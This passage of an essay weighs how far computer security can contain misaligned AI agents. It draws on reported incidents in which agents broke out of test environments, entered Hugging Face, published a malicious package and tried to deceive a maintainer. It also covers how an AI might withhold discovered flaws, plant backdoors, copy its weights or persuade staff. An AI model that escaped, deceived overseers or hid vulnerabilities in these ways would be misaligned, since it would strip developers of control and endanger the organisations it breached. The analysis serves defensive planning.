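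Repairing that vulnerability would have stopped this intrusion. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that an OpenAI executive told the parliamentary inquiry the breach was "not super-sophisticated". He also agreed that it might never have come to light if the company had not emailed the operator in September. By then OpenAI had found other cases, and it has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. In one incident, agents used an exposed access key for a Victorian health reporting system, and no software repair would have prevented that.

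| Incident | What failed | Would hardened software have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents reach the internet | Unknown flaws in a shared service, a shared password, and an alarm that did not stop the test | Only if someone had found every usable flaw first |
| OpenAI's agents enter Hugging Face | Flaws in dataset processing, and credentials left in public | Probably for production systems, but not for users' accounts |
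| Claude attacks a company with the fictional target's name | An open network, and weak protection at the company | Partly, though better passwords and settings mattered more |
| Claude publishes a malicious package | An open network, and a scanner that trusted the package | No, but isolating the package would have limited the damage |
| Claude breaks into a web application | An open network, an exposed page and a common flaw | Perhaps, if the company had also removed the exposed page |
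| AISI's agent presses a maintainer | Excess permission to use the internet, and an appeal to human trust | No, because the maintainer's decision was the barrier |
| An OpenAI agent enters the Medicare portal | A flaw in the service | Yes |

Repaired software would fairly clearly have constrained the agent in the Medicare case and in Hugging Face's production systems. In most of the other cases, settings, permissions and trust mattered at least as much as software flaws. The table probably understates the value of repairs, though, because an agent has no reason to search for a difficult flaw while an easy password works, and flaws may matter more once people fix the passwords.

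### An AI that already has access

An AI doesn't need an exploit to do what its developers let it do. OpenAI's agents built their message board with the password they had, and an agent employed to write software could add a backdoor as part of its ordinary work. Fixing buffer overflows doesn't prevent this kind of action.

Security also includes deciding who may do what, which partly answers the objection. In DARPA's helicopter and quadcopter tests, attackers with administrator access to one partition could not get into the flight controls. An AI could likewise have complete control of a test machine but no connection to the machines that hold its weights. OpenAI now blocks direct or indirect internet access for its high-risk research work and provides a cached service for tasks that need material from the web.

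Such limits make agents somewhat less useful. OpenAI had allowed access to packages, and AISI had allowed internet access, because agents needed them. A test of exploit writing can run with copies of a few tools, but an agent that manages a company's cloud servers needs power over them to do its job, so the limits would have to apply to particular actions, such as deleting backups or creating new administrators. A misaligned AI could misuse any remaining permission without having to break in.

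### Persuading people

The AISI incident supports Yudkowsky's objection with some of the evidence that his own experiment lacked. The agent failed, but it tried deception without being told to, and it might have succeeded if it had been more convincing or the maintainer more tired.

Hardening software may also lead attackers to target people more. Participants in the discussion summarised by the Federation of American Scientists expected human attackers to do this as AI helps defenders find and patch flaws faster. The same reasoning applies to an AI that takes whichever route is easiest.

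Organisations can limit what one persuaded person can do. If copying weights requires two people's approval, and each would wrongly agree 10% of the time, the chance that both wrongly agree is 1% if their decisions are independent. They may not be, because the same story can convince both. Still, a rule for weights can be very strict, since hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to send them to an outside computer, whereas an open-source maintainer has to consider code from strangers every week and cannot refuse it all.

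Persuasion also takes time and creates witnesses. AISI's agent had to argue in public, where people could question it. An AI that can send private messages to thousands of people would have a better chance of persuading someone, so limiting whom it can contact helps even if nobody can make the recipients harder to fool.

### An AI that finds and fixes the flaws

Developers increasingly use AI to secure their own systems. OpenAI plans to have its models regularly test the defences of its research environments. If such a model were misaligned, it might omit a flaw from its report or write a patch that introduces another vulnerability.

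A bad patch is the easier problem, because people and other tools can examine it, although automatic checks already miss many honest mistakes.

If a model doesn't report a flaw, developers have no report to examine, but they could plant some flaws and count how many it reports. If it reports all 50 of 50 planted flaws, they can be 95% confident that it withholds fewer than about 6% of flaws like those. This assumes that the model cannot tell planted flaws from real ones. If it can, it could report all 50 and still withhold a real flaw that it could exploit.

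The developer's best protection is to avoid relying on the same model for everything. A company could have another developer's model look for flaws in the machines that hold its own model's weights, and have its own staff control the network limits. This would cost more and give an outsider access to sensitive systems, which is another risk.

### Flaws that nobody else can find

OpenAI's agents found flaws that neither the company nor the software's maker knew about. A more capable AI might find flaws in every program that its developers consider secure, including the programs that confine it.

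Defenders can run a similar model first and fix the vulnerabilities it finds. This is one of the best arguments for using AI in defence, and it holds as long as the defenders' model is about as good as the one they are guarding against. The argument is weakest for a new model, because its developers have to confine it with defences that older models helped to build, before they know what vulnerabilities it can find.

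Defenders can also give the AI less to attack. A machine with no network connection cannot send data through a flawed package service, however capable the program running on it. Formal verification can help secure the small parts that have to remain, such as the code that separates partitions.

Developers build AI systems to be useful, and a useful system has to take in questions and send out answers. Even perfect security around the machine would let those answers through, and people might act on them.

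### Whether buying time is enough

Security that only delays an AI is valuable if people use the delay to respond. At Hugging Face, agents went from running code in one part of the system to administrator access across several clusters in under 13 hours. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging worrying behaviour, and staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This process could interrupt an intrusion as slow as the one at Hugging Face well before it got that far, if the monitor detects the first signs and staff follow the rule.

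OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too optimistic, because the company made it afterwards, about behaviour it already knew of. The 27 June alarm gave the company two weeks' warning, but the extra time did not help.

Victims can also use AI to act faster. Hugging Face detected the intrusion with help from a language model that sorted its security alerts. It then used models to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job it says would usually take days. Its staff first tried commercial models, which refused because the attack logs looked like a hacking attempt, so they switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines. A defender who has to look for a suitable model during an attack loses some of the time gained through good security.

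Delay matters most before an AI can copy itself. While the only copy is on the developer's machines, staff can stop it and study what it did, as OpenAI did with the research model it shut down in July. Once a copy is running somewhere else, pausing the original does not stop the copy.

### Which routes security can limit

Security can probably limit the copying of weights more than any other route. The weights are large, they are stored in known places, and few people need to move them. The developer can put several independent barriers around them without waiting for others to fix their software. A copy also needs suitable computers to run on, which gives cloud companies another chance to notice it.

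Security can also work well for a particular target, such as the control systems of a power grid. The owner can disconnect them from the internet, remove unnecessary software and watch the few remaining connections. An AI would then have to get through those barriers or find an insider to help.

Keeping an AI out of every computer on the internet is much harder than keeping it out of a particular one. Suppose that one in 1,000 systems on the internet has an easy way in. An agent that scans 9,000 systems, as Claude did, would find about nine of them. If owners fixed 90% of the weak systems, the agent would still have a 59% chance of finding at least one. Better general security would reduce how many machines an AI could take over, and therefore how much computing power it could gather, but it probably wouldn't stop the AI from taking over any.

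Better security helps least against harm that an AI can cause using the access it has been given. If a company lets an AI run its payments, the AI can send money to the wrong people without exploiting any vulnerability. The company can cap the size of each payment and require approval for new recipients, but it still has to trust the AI within those limits.
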